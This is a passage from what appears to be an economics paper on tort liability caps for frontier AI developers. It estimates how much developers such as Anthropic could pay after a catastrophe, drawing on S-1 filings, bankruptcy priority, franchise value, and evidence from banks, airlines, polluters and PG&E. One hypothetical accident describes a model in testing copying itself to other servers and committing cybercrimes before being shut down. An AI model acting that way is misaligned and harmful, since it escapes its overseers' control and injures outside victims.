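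Economists disagree about which liability rule this discount favors. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence, including for a corporation, and attributes this to the different probabilities of having to pay under the two rules. Miceli and Segerson find that negligence produces efficient care over a wider range of assets, and that it prevents overspending because a firm gains nothing by exceeding due care. Their result assumes that courts apply the standard accurately and ignore other possible causes of an accident. For rare catastrophes, how courts apply the standard and treat other possible causes is likely to affect care far more than the discount does.

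### Choosing a model for an AI safety decision

Many precautions affect both the probability and the size of an accident. Releasing a model to a few users first may reveal a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it, and limits how many copies are running if someone does. For such precautions, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that a firm with little to lose takes some care but too little, and that its care jumps to the best level once it has enough to lose.

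| Safety decision | What it mainly lowers | Likely effect of a lower cap |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters, protection of the model against theft | Probability | Gradual cuts under strict liability; under negligence, possibly none until a threshold |
| Shutdown systems, limits on what an AI agent can reach | Size of the harm | Full care until a threshold, then none, under either rule |
| Staged release, testing for dangerous abilities | Both | Gradual cuts at low caps and a jump at the threshold |

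The classification depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that lets anyone download the model gives up one means of limiting the damage, because it cannot shut down every copy.

The law is less settled than the economics. Ramakrishnan reports that US courts have only begun to decide the first major group of tort suits over general-purpose AI models. Several suits allege that a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, and developers have answered that they took reasonable precautions. These cases may show how courts judge a developer's care, but they don't establish which liability rule would apply to a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars. If the $900 billion firm is choosing how much to spend on prevention, a cap between $184 billion and $500 billion would reduce its care under strict liability. Under negligence, the cap would do so only if courts often blamed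 careful developers or excused careless ones because the accident might have happened anyway.

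## What frontier AI developers could pay

An estimate of W, the most a developer could pay, can start from its cash, net assets, market value or liability insurance. None of these equals W, and for a frontier AI developer the largest can be more than ten times the smallest.

### Four measures of the ceiling

A company could pay out its cash and the investments it can sell quickly without selling any of its business. This total can understate W because claimants can also reach buildings, computers and patents. It can overstate W because large lawsuits take years, and the company may spend the money before a court orders it to pay.

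Net assets, or equity, are a company's assets minus its debts, but they are a poor measure of what an AI developer could pay. Accounting rules generally treat research as an expense, so a model the company trained itself may barely count among its assets. The accounts also leave out most contracts for future purchases, which become debts only as the supplier delivers. Trout adds that an AI start-up's assets are mostly intangible or consist of its staff. Intangible assets may sell for little in a bankruptcy, and staff can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete agreements.

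Market value is the total price of a company's shares. It reflects investors' expectations of future profits, so for a fast-growing developer it is usually by far the largest figure. Claimants cannot collect from the shareholders, but they can reach some of this value through the company, which could sell new shares to pay them. In a bankruptcy reorganization, they might also receive shares in the surviving business. Either way, the amount they recover depends on what the business is worth after its model has caused a catastrophe, when it might have lost its customers or its permission to operate.

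Liability insurance brings in money from outside the company, but only for harms the policy covers. Trout describes three kinds of policy AI developers are likely to hold. Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay if a carelessly built AI agent gave wrong information or wrote faulty code. Commercial general liability insurance might pay if an AI agent built into a physical product injured someone. A few cyber policies might pay if an agent created a security hole.

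Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. These exclusions cover several of the AI catastrophes people worry about most. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. In Trout's example, a company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, and the insurer pays at most $5 million for all of them.

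Most insurance policies do not mention AI. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favor, which helps developers for now, but insurers are adding exclusions for AI. CSIS recommends that state and federal regulators meet before these exclusions become standard.

Putting the measures together gives a rough formula:

W ≈ cash + what everything else would fetch after the accident + insurance that covers the harm − claims that rank ahead of the victims

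### Who gets paid before the victims

When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its creditors collect in roughly this order:

1. Secured lenders take the property that the company pledged to them, up to the amount they are owed.
2. Next come the costs of the bankruptcy, including whatever the company buys while the case is running, and then some wages and taxes.
3. General creditors share what remains. Accident victims are usually in this group, along with suppliers and ordinary bondholders, and each receives the same percentage of what it is owed.
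4. Shareholders get anything left over.

Suppliers of computing power can recover more than their place in this list suggests. A bankrupt developer that wants to keep running its models has to keep paying for computers, and those payments come before the victims' claims. A supplier that leases equipment to the developer can generally take it back. A supplier that owes the developer money can usually subtract that debt from its own claim.

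The last of these rights could matter for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of the company's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it computing power. If these companies were holding customers' payments when Anthropic went bankrupt, they might be able to keep some of that money.

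### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic's figures are unusually recent and detailed. On October 26, 2026, it published a Form S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It amended the form on November 2 and November 10. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, when the company was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

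According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the October filing shows that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. The difference may be longer-term investments, and it matters little here.

Anthropic's IPO raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would bring the total to about $212 billion if Anthropic received all the proceeds. Existing shareholders planned to sell some of their own shares in the offering, and they keep the money from those. But Anthropic also planned a separate $26 billion placement of shares. Tully expected Anthropic to end the year with well over $200 billion, so $200 billion is a reasonable round figure for its cash.

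Nearly all of this money came from investors. Anthropic's operations generated only $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second, and an operating loss of $567 million. At the third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion.

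The filing also shows why net assets can mislead. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of it came from an increase in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, the shares it owed the noteholders did too, and its accounts recorded the increase as a loss. It had not paid out that money, and noteholders who become shareholders no longer compete with accident victims for the company's assets in a bankruptcy.

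Market value has the opposite problem, because it can change enormously in a day. Anthropic's shares ended their first day of trading at just over $97, 17 percent above the IPO price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). For a company worth about $1.5 trillion, that is a rise of more than $200 billion, which exceeds all the cash in the October filing. A catastrophe could lower the market value by much more.

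Insurance adds little to what a developer could pay for the largest harms. Anthropic disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also told investors that a single insurer, or the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Such warnings tend to be pessimistic because companies write them partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. But Anthropic's experience with a much smaller claim supports this warning. It settled authors' claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that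 its insurance did not cover the full amount.

Sellers also notes that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. After a widespread accident, some of those parties could have claims against the company alongside the victims.

### How computing contracts could shrink the victims' share

Anthropic has committed to spending far more on computing than it has in cash. Mowshowitz put the commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion. The total was $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment and $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

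Under the contracts, Anthropic pays for the computers it normally uses to earn its revenue. After a catastrophe, these contracts could reduce what victims receive.

Anthropic might spend its cash on computing before the victims win their case. It owes $70.7 billion under its computing contracts in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the contracts may require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. If its customers left and it kept paying for a year before going bankrupt, its $200 billion would shrink to about $129 billion. According to EconoTimes, chief executive Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth so that it can still meet its obligations. That prepares it for weak demand, but a catastrophe caused by one of its models could reduce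 sales much more.

The suppliers might also compete with victims for a bankrupt company's assets. The company can usually reject a contract, but the supplier then has a claim for its losses that ranks equally with the victims' claims.

The size of those claims is very uncertain. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel about $441 billion, or 70 percent, of the $630 billion in computing contracts listed in October. *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a note from the investment firm AdValorem, implies a higher figure of about $682 billion. It reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total either came with a right to cancel or depended on conditions that had to be met first.

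But suppliers can claim only what they lose, and they could reduce their losses by renting the computers to somebody else. If they recovered three-quarters of the $441 billion in contracts this way, their claims would be about $110 billion. US bankruptcy law also limits what landlords can claim for future rent, which might reduce the claims for leased buildings.

Suppose Anthropic owes $500 billion to the victims of a catastrophe and has $200 billion for all its general creditors, leaving aside insurance and the value of its business. The victims' share depends on the size of the suppliers' claims:

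| Suppliers' claims | Victims collect | For each dollar owed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 billion | 40 cents |
| $110 billion | $164 billion | 33 cents |
| $441 billion | $106 billion | 21 cents |

A catastrophe that frightened customers away from AI in general, or led governments to shut models down, would make the computers harder to rent out. The suppliers' claims would therefore be largest when the victims most needed the money.

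These rival claims also complicate the rule that a cap above the payment ceiling has no effect, because that rule assumes the victims are the only creditors. Suppose the company has $200 billion, it owes suppliers $110 billion, and the law caps damages at $300 billion. The victims can now claim only $300 billion, so their share of the total debt falls and they collect $146 billion instead of $164 billion. The other $18 billion goes to the suppliers. The shareholders lose everything with or without the cap, so the cap does not change the company's incentive to take care, but it leaves the victims worse off.

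### Other developers

The next table sets Anthropic beside other developers. The dates matter, because some of these companies have changed a great deal within a year.

| Developer | Figures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $131 billion on hand, before a share sale that raised $81.3 billion; market value about $1.5 trillion | October–November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Raised $122 billion; investors valued it at $852 billion | March 2026 |
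| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Raised $75 billion; valued at $1.77 trillion | June 2026 |
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon | Each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the low trillions | Mid-2025 |
| Mistral, a French start-up | Revenue of about $30 million a year; valued at about $6 billion | Mid-2025 |
| DeepSeek, a Chinese developer | Publishes no accounts | – |

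The figures for the four largest companies and Mistral come from Trout's survey of the industry. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were highly profitable, so they could have paid a large judgment out of a few years' earnings even if their assets were hard to sell. They can also raise money quickly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions a plan by Google to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. The plan is some evidence of Google's access to capital, but money spent on data centers is harder for claimants to collect than cash.

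OpenAI's $852 billion valuation comes from a private funding round, in which a small number of investors agreed on a price. Nobody could sell the whole company for that sum after a disaster. Trout also points out that it is unclear how much of their investment OpenAI's backers have secured with collateral. Any backers with collateral would be paid before the victims.

Trout considered xAI less likely to be judgment-proof than one would expect from its revenue, partly because Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, backed it. But limited liability protects Musk's personal fortune, so that money would help victims only if he chose to rescue the company. Claimants also might not be able to reach SpaceX's assets if the liable company were its subsidiary.

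Mistral, at the other end of the scale, is valued at $6 billion. A liability of that size would use up all the proceeds from selling the company, even at full value.

### Judgments across borders

A developer's worldwide assets can also overstate W, because a court can usually seize only property within its own country. To collect elsewhere, victims have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

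Americans harmed by a Chinese model would find it especially hard to collect damages. The United States and China have no treaty for enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts can still enforce an American judgment if they find that American courts would do the same for a Chinese one, and a court in Wuhan did so in 2017 in a small commercial dispute. Chinese courts would probably not do the same for a ruinous judgment against a leading Chinese technology company.

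DeepSeek releases its models' weights, the files that contain a trained model, so people in other countries can run the models on their own computers. A developer like this can have millions of foreign users but very little property in their countries. American victims might therefore be able to collect almost nothing from it, even if it were rich, and an American liability cap would hardly matter to it.

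Foreign victims of an American developer are in a better position because most US states have statutes for enforcing foreign money judgments. Their courts can still refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction or treated the defendant unfairly. After a worldwide catastrophe, these victims would compete with American ones for the same assets.

### Are the largest developers judgment-proof?

In the 2025 article, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay an unexpected liability of $20 billion. Trout thought it entirely plausible that such a liability would bankrupt many of the start-ups and leave victims with only part of what they were owed. Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to raise the money, but only if the disaster did not scare off their investors.

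Trout's assessment is out of date for Anthropic. When Trout wrote, the company was worth around $60 billion and had about $2 billion in annualized revenue. By November 2026, it could have paid $20 billion several times over from its cash alone.

Trout was surprised to conclude that being judgment-proof is probably not the main reason the industry might take too little care. Trout thinks Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because competition and overconfidence affect them more.

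Others see the problem as much more serious. According to Trout, Gabriel Weil and Trout's own earlier work both treat judgment-proofness as the industry's main distortion. Weil would prefer insurance that pays only after a developer has used up its own assets. Benjamin Gil Friedman's 2025 proposal for shared residual liability goes further and would make the other frontier developers pay whatever a bankrupt one could not. Both ideas would be useful mainly if harms could exceed what a developer owns.

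Much of this disagreement disappears once the size of the harm is specified. Trout's $20 billion is roughly the most coverage a company can buy from commercial insurers, not a forecast of what an AI catastrophe would cost. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and Trout found no company whose combined coverage exceeded about $20 billion.

Insurers as a group have much more than that. Trout puts the surplus capital of US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. But that capital has to support policies of every kind, whose total coverage Trout roughly estimates at $30 trillion to $45 trillion. LawAI explains that insurers must also hold more capital against losses that are hard to predict. This makes them reluctant to commit much of their capital to one AI company.

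A $20 billion test therefore suits Trout's question of how much good compulsory insurance would do. If a company already has far more than $20 billion to lose, another $20 billion of coverage will not make it much more careful. The test does not show whether the company could pay for the damage from something like a pandemic.

Anthropic's figures give very different answers for three sizes of harm, counting its cash as $200 billion and leaving out other creditors:

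| Harm | Share that its cash would cover | Share that its November market value would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | All | All |
| $500 billion | 40% | All |
| $16 trillion, the estimated US cost of COVID-19 | About 1% | About 9% |

The last column greatly overstates what developers could pay, since the shares would not keep their November price after a catastrophe. Sharing the bill among developers would help, but not enough for a harm as large as the pandemic. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were together worth about $4.1 trillion at the valuations above, roughly a quarter of the pandemic's $16 trillion in harm.

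Trout is therefore right that the richest developers can pay for a $20 billion accident, but a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any of them has, as Weil and Friedman argue. A $100 billion cap would not change what Anthropic pays after a $20 billion accident, but after a $500 billion accident it would let the company keep half its cash.

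## The value of staying in business

Anthropic's market value in November 2026 was several times its cash, because investors expected large profits in later years. Franchise value (V) is how much a firm's expected future profits are worth beyond what its assets would sell for today. It comes from things like loyal customers, skilled staff or a lead over rivals, which are hard to sell separately.

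If a catastrophe could destroy an AI developer's franchise value, its owners stand to lose more than the assets it holds today. How much a liability cap would reassure them depends on how the accident affects the business.

### How owners lose the future

A company that cannot pay its debts may shut down. Its future profits then disappear or go to rivals, and its creditors share whatever its assets sell for.

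An AI developer may also reorganize in bankruptcy. If it owes more than the whole business is worth, the court normally cancels the old shares and the creditors receive new ones, which is called an equity wipe-out. The business may keep its staff and customers, but its former owners get none of the later profits.

Either way the old owners lose everything, but the victims do better in a reorganization, because their new shares carry some of the franchise value. If A is what the firm's saleable assets would fetch and s is the fraction of the franchise value that survives the accident, then, leaving aside insurance and rival creditors,

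W = A + sV

The owners lose the part of the franchise that the accident destroys, plus whatever they have to pay:

Loss without a cap = (1 − s)V + min(h, W)

Loss with a cap = (1 − s)V + min(h, W, K)

A cap can reduce only the payment. It does nothing to bring back customers who have left.

### When the business outlives the accident

Suppose a firm with $100 billion of saleable assets and $800 billion of franchise value causes an accident and owes $500 billion in damages.

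Suppose first that the franchise survives intact. The firm is still worth $900 billion, so it can pay the whole claim, though it would have to raise $400 billion by selling new shares or giving shares to the victims. The owners lose $500 billion without a cap and $20 billion with a $20 billion cap.

Now suppose the accident destroys the franchise, perhaps because customers leave or the government bans the firm's models. Without a cap, the owners lose $900 billion, of which the victims collect only $100 billion. With the cap, the owners still lose the $800 billion franchise and pay $20 billion, for a total of $820 billion.

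The table adds two cases in between.

| Franchise value that survives | Victims collect without a cap | Owners lose without a cap | Owners lose with a $20 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $500 billion | $500 billion | $20 billion |
| Half | $500 billion | $900 billion | $420 billion |
| A quarter | $300 billion | $900 billion | $620 billion |
| None | $100 billion | $900 billion | $820 billion |

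A cap matters most when the business would survive the accident. In that case the cap removes 96 percent of the owners' loss, compared with 9 percent when the accident destroys the business. On the probability curve from the earlier $500 billion example, the cap raises the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 2 percent if the business would survive, but only from 0.056 percent to 0.061 percent if it would not.

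In that case, the firm was never judgment-proof for a $500 billion harm. Without the cap, its owners would have had the full amount at stake and taken the level of care that is best for society, so the cap alone causes the shortfall in care.

Bankruptcy can also destroy some of the value of a business that the accident left unharmed. In *How Costly Is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?*, Andrade and Kaplan (1997) studied 31 companies that had borrowed heavily and then struggled to pay their debts, and estimated that the distress cost 10 to 20 percent of firm value. At that rate, bankruptcy would cost the $900 billion firm another $90 billion to $180 billion. A $20 billion cap would also prevent this loss by letting the firm avoid bankruptcy. The estimate comes from much smaller companies that had not caused a catastrophe, so it is only a rough guide here.

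A developer's business is most likely to survive an accident when the victims are not its customers. Trout distinguishes such accidents from product accidents, which harm customers. In one of Trout's examples of a product accident, an AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down systems built on a major technology platform. Customers harmed by the bug would have a reason to switch developers. In an example with outside victims, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Customers who lost nothing might keep using the company's other models, unless a government stopped them. Market pressure is weaker in such a case, so a low liability cap would remove more of the developer's incentive to take care.

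### When the fear of failure changes how careful a firm is

Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric study a firm's incentive to survive in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017). Trout explains that a firm in their model can fail because of an accident or poor profits. Either way, its owners lose its assets and future profits. Spending on care makes an accident that ruins the firm less likely, but it also uses up money the firm might need to get through a bad year.

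If accidents are the main threat to the firm's survival, it may take more care than is efficient, meaning more than a firm with unlimited funds would take under strict liability. If poor profits are the main threat, care can fall below both the efficient level and the level the ordinary judgment-proof model predicts. Evans and Gilpatric find the same pattern whether care lowers the probability of an accident or its severity.

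Suppose an accident would cause $150 billion of harm, and the example firm has only its $100 billion of saleable assets to pay with. If nobody will lend it the other $50 billion, it shuts down and its owners lose $900 billion, six times the harm. On the same curve as before, efficient spending on care is about $0.9 billion, but the firm would spend $1.8 billion.

A $90 billion cap would reduce what this firm's victims collect after an accident only from $100 billion to $90 billion. But the firm would survive, so its owners would lose $90 billion instead of $900 billion. They would cut spending on care to $0.64 billion, and the accident would become ten times as likely. A $110 billion cap would change nothing, because the firm could not pay that much either.

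This case is weakest in assuming that nobody will lend to the business. A business with $800 billion of future profits should be able to raise $50 billion, and then its owners would lose only the $150 billion. The business would take excessive care only if something kept it from raising money, or if an accident would directly destroy its future profits.

For the opposite result, return to the $500 billion accident that destroys the franchise. Suppose that each $1 billion the firm spends on safety raises its chance of commercial failure by one percentage point. Since failure would cost the owners $900 billion, that extra risk costs them $9 billion. A dollar of safety then effectively costs them $10, and their best choice satisfies

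0.04 · exp(−x/0.5) · 900 = 10

The firm's best choice is to spend about $0.64 billion on safety. A firm with only $100 billion to lose and no future profits to protect would spend $0.69 billion. Franchise value therefore makes the firm slightly less careful, not more careful as expected, because safety spending also puts the franchise at risk.

A $1 billion expense would hardly endanger a firm with $100 billion in assets, but a safety measure that delayed an important product might endanger it, even if the measure cost little to carry out.

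### The dispute over remedies

Evans and Gilpatric conclude that a minimum asset requirement is a better remedy than compulsory insurance, because financial distress causes the problem. They think this would hold even if insurers could observe exactly how much care a firm took. Trout disagrees for three reasons.

A rule that forces a firm to close when its assets fall below a set level brings the firm closer to closing. Trout thinks Evans and Gilpatric confuse a firm that has plenty of assets with one that is under an extra constraint.

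Trout also rejects their claim that insurance delays the cost of liability. Insurance spreads the cost over time, so a firm pays some of it earlier, as premiums, and some later. Large premiums might make accident risk more prominent in the firm's planning, but coverage might make that risk feel more manageable. Trout does not think we can tell from theory which effect is stronger.

Trout also objects that insurers can do more than adjust prices. They can refuse to cover a firm, set safety rules or pay for safety research. Trout expects these methods to guarantee a minimum level of safety but not to produce the efficient level.

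The objection to asset requirements is strongest when the firm is never allowed to spend the required money. If owners had to put in more capital at the start and the firm could draw on it in a bad year, the rule would reduce distress, as Evans and Gilpatric want. But the firm might then spend the money before an accident happened. Neither remedy removes the temptation to spend less on safety to beat a rival, and nor does a liability cap. A cap makes failure through an accident less likely but does not change the risk of commercial failure, so the commercial risk has more influence on what the firm does.

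### Evidence from banks, airlines and polluters

Banking offers the most direct evidence that owners take fewer risks when they have a valuable future to protect. A bank's charter value, or franchise value, comes partly from a licence that keeps competitors out. US deposit insurance charged banks a fixed rate however risky they were, which gave their owners a reason to take risks. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why serious trouble began only in the 1980s, after the system had worked well for most of 50 years.

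Keeley tested the explanation that growing competition had reduced charter values, so bank owners had less to lose by failing. *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (Keeley, 1988), an earlier version of the research, describes data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that banks with lower charter values took more risk and held less capital. Later studies of charter value and risk have had mixed results. The banking evidence also concerns financial risk, which can bring owners higher returns directly, whereas neglecting safety only saves them money or time.

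In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly the smaller ones. Rose compared the accident records of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin reduces the chance that accidents were causing the low profits. The comparison also accounted for the number and length of each airline's flights, its experience and its operating conditions.

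The result is notable because passengers, employees, insurers and the federal government all watch airline safety. But accidents were rare even in this large sample. Airlines averaged about 1.3 a year, of which only about 0.17 were fatal, so Rose had to combine fatal and nonfatal accidents.

A later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated pattern. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, the airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent that an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely. Managers may be most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would let them reach a target.

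Pollution is a closer parallel to AI accidents that harm outsiders, since the victims are often not customers. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge 2023) followed about 350 US firms that held water pollution permits and eventually went bankrupt. As bankruptcy approached, they exceeded their permitted limits 50 percent more often. After they filed, their compliance returned to its earlier level. This recovery makes it less likely that the firms were just badly run and would have polluted anyway.

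Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that US firms had more spills when their current or past cash flow was low. Future cash flow was not related to spills. In two natural experiments, where outside events changed firms' finances, spills rose after firms lost money and fell after they gained it. Spills were also more common at firms whose sales were growing fast, perhaps because growth takes money and staff away from safety.

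*Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* (2024) reports that distressed firms pollute more intensively, especially where the risk of environmental liability is high. This pattern fits owners who have little left to lose and are willing to gamble. If fear of liability were their strongest motive, they would be most careful where that risk is high.

Except for Keeley's, these studies mostly measure whether a firm is short of money, not whether it has a valuable future. A distressed firm may neglect safety because it cannot afford it or because its owners no longer expect to keep the business. A cap on damages would not affect the first problem and could make the second worse.

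### What PG&E's shareholders kept

PG&E, a California electricity and gas utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its equipment started several deadly wildfires. It left bankruptcy in mid-2020 with its business largely intact. People in its territory still needed electricity, and most could not choose another company to deliver it.

The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that PG&E agreed to pay more than $25 billion for losses from the fires. Insurance companies and California governments received their settlements entirely in cash. The fire victims' settlement was nominally worth $13.5 billion, but only half was in cash, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments*. The rest was PG&E stock, which a trust would sell to pay the victims.

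The victims therefore depended on the share price of the company that had harmed them. In 2021, the shares traded at about $10 and needed to reach about $14 for the settlement to be worth the full $13.5 billion, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better*. By the end of June that year, the trust had paid out $436.4 million, or 3.2 percent of the promised amount. The price later recovered. The trust sold about 478 million shares in nine sales, and InsuranceNewsNet put the total raised for victims at more than $14 billion.

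The fire victims still did not recover all their losses. The Fire Victim Trust (2026) had awarded claimants $19.57 billion and paid them $13.96 billion by the end of October 2026. Its final payment, made more than seven years after PG&E filed for bankruptcy, brought the total paid to 71.25 percent of each award.

PG&E's old shareholders lost most of the value of their shares, but they were not wiped out. The company had about 529 million shares before the reorganization and roughly two billion afterward, so the original shares made up about a quarter of the company. At $10 each, they were worth around $5 billion, down from more than $30 billion before the 2017 fires.

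Shareholders are supposed to be paid last, but they kept some value even though the victims were not paid in full, because the settlement fixed the victims' total before the trust had valued their claims. That total worked much like a cap, equal to about 69 percent of what the trust eventually awarded. A bankruptcy plan can therefore limit payments to victims even when no statute does, so claimants might not collect everything a surviving AI company was worth.

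Because PG&E stayed in business, a $1 billion statutory cap on its wildfire liability would have saved it about $24 billion in settlements, mostly at the expense of victims and their insurers. An AI developer's customers can leave much more easily than PG&E's could, so its business might not hold up as well after an accident. But even a company that faces strong competition can survive one, as BP did after Deepwater Horizon.

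### Who would feel the loss at an AI developer

Franchise value influences decisions only to the extent that the decision-makers expect to bear its loss. Many investors own shares in several AI companies. If one developer failed and $400 billion of its $800 billion franchise value moved to rivals, investors who owned the same percentage of every company would recover half their loss. They would have less reason to demand caution from any one company than owners with all their money in it.

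They would have no such protection if the accident turned customers or governments against AI in general. Trout compares this possibility to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. But a careless developer would bear only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, and a careful one could still lose its franchise because of a rival's accident. Both facts weaken each developer's incentive to spend money on preventing such an accident.

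Founders and employees often have much of their wealth in one company, which gives them a stronger reason to protect it. But stock options can weaken that reason. An option lets its holder buy shares at a fixed price, so it gains value if a gamble succeeds but cannot fall below zero if the gamble fails. Employees of a listed company can also sell their shares before an accident happens. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who observes that managers usually stay in their positions for only a few years, which makes it hard to hold them accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

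Even owners with a lot to lose may overlook a remote danger. Trout cites psychological research in which people either greatly overweight very small probabilities or treat them as zero. Trout also notes that firms tend to manage such risks better in older industries that have already had catastrophes. Frontier AI is a young industry. Its leaders often talk about catastrophe, so they have not overlooked the danger, but they may still believe their own company is less likely than others to cause one.

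Competition between developers is a more serious limit on how far the value of staying in business encourages caution. Trout argues that for many AI start-ups, falling behind competitors is a more obvious threat to survival than a rare liability. A large franchise value does not guarantee caution, because a firm can also lose it by being too slow.

Suppose the $900 billion firm could delay a model by three months and cut the chance of a ruinous accident from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. The delay would save its owners $0.9 billion in expected losses. But if the delay also let a rival take 1 percent of the franchise value, it would cost the owners $8 billion, so they would not delay. Removing a cap would hardly change this decision, since the owners already stand to lose almost everything in the accident.

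The model's assumptions are also less likely to hold for a company betting on a new product. Evans and Gilpatric assume that profits cluster around one typical level, but they acknowledge that a major product launch may end in either great success or failure. Trout adds that a firm's care may then rise and fall irregularly as its assets grow, so more wealth would not reliably make such a firm safer.

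Spending commitments that depend on growth make a delay more dangerous. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing contracts. Tully reports that the company earned less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. Growth produced that improvement, and a long pause could reverse it while Anthropic still owed payments on its contracts. Anthropic has a large cash reserve, so a short delay would not threaten its survival, and the studies of firms close to bankruptcy apply better to a struggling start-up than to Anthropic today.

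Alphabet's customers might go on using its search and advertising businesses after an accident involving one of its AI models. If claimants could collect damages from those businesses, Alphabet's owners would have a strong reason to prevent a very large harm, and a low liability cap would take away most of that reason.

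## Firms that shrink their own exposed assets

A firm can lower its own payment ceiling, W, through asset partitioning, which means putting assets out of claimants' reach by placing a risky activity in a separate company or by pledging assets to lenders. Alphabet, for example, decides how to divide its business among the companies in its group, and whether claimants could reach its search and advertising profits depends on which of those companies was liable for the accident. One possible defense of liability caps is that if a cap made partitioning less worthwhile, firms might leave more of their assets exposed, and victims might collect more.

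Most models of judgment-proof firms take a firm's wealth as given. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) criticizes that assumption. In its model, the owners of a firm that an accident could bankrupt take out any spare cash as dividends, because claimants might otherwise seize it. Beard found that such firms may spend too much on care, because they discount money that claimants might seize anyway. That discount disappears when the owners could have kept the whole dollar for themselves.

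Real firms also have reasons to keep cash. Anthropic needs its roughly $200 billion to pay for computing, so it could not simply hand the money to its shareholders.

### Five ways to put assets out of reach

The simplest method is a thinly funded subsidiary. Suppose a parent company with $100 billion wants to offer a hazardous service. It sets up a subsidiary, gives it $5 billion, and licenses it the technology it needs for a fee that returns most of the profits to the parent. If the service causes $500 billion in harm, the subsidiary goes bankrupt and the victims share its $5 billion, while the parent keeps the other $95 billion.

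A firm can also pay a small outside company to do the dangerous work. Customers are generally not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, although there are exceptions for unusually dangerous jobs. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, models a firm that hires someone who may be unable to pay a penalty. The larger the hired party's share of the penalty, the less care it takes, because it might never pay that share in full. A regulator who wants as few accidents as possible should therefore penalize the firm that did the hiring. (Pommey adds that this can produce too much care if the hired party has most of the bargaining power.)

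Another method is to split one business into many small companies. Some shipowners put each tanker in its own company, so that a spill exposes only that ship to claims rather than the whole fleet. New York taxi owners did much the same in the 1990s. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) describes large fleets divided into companies that each held two or three medallions, the licences required to operate cabs. One accident victim won $3.2 million from a jury and settled for $132,000.

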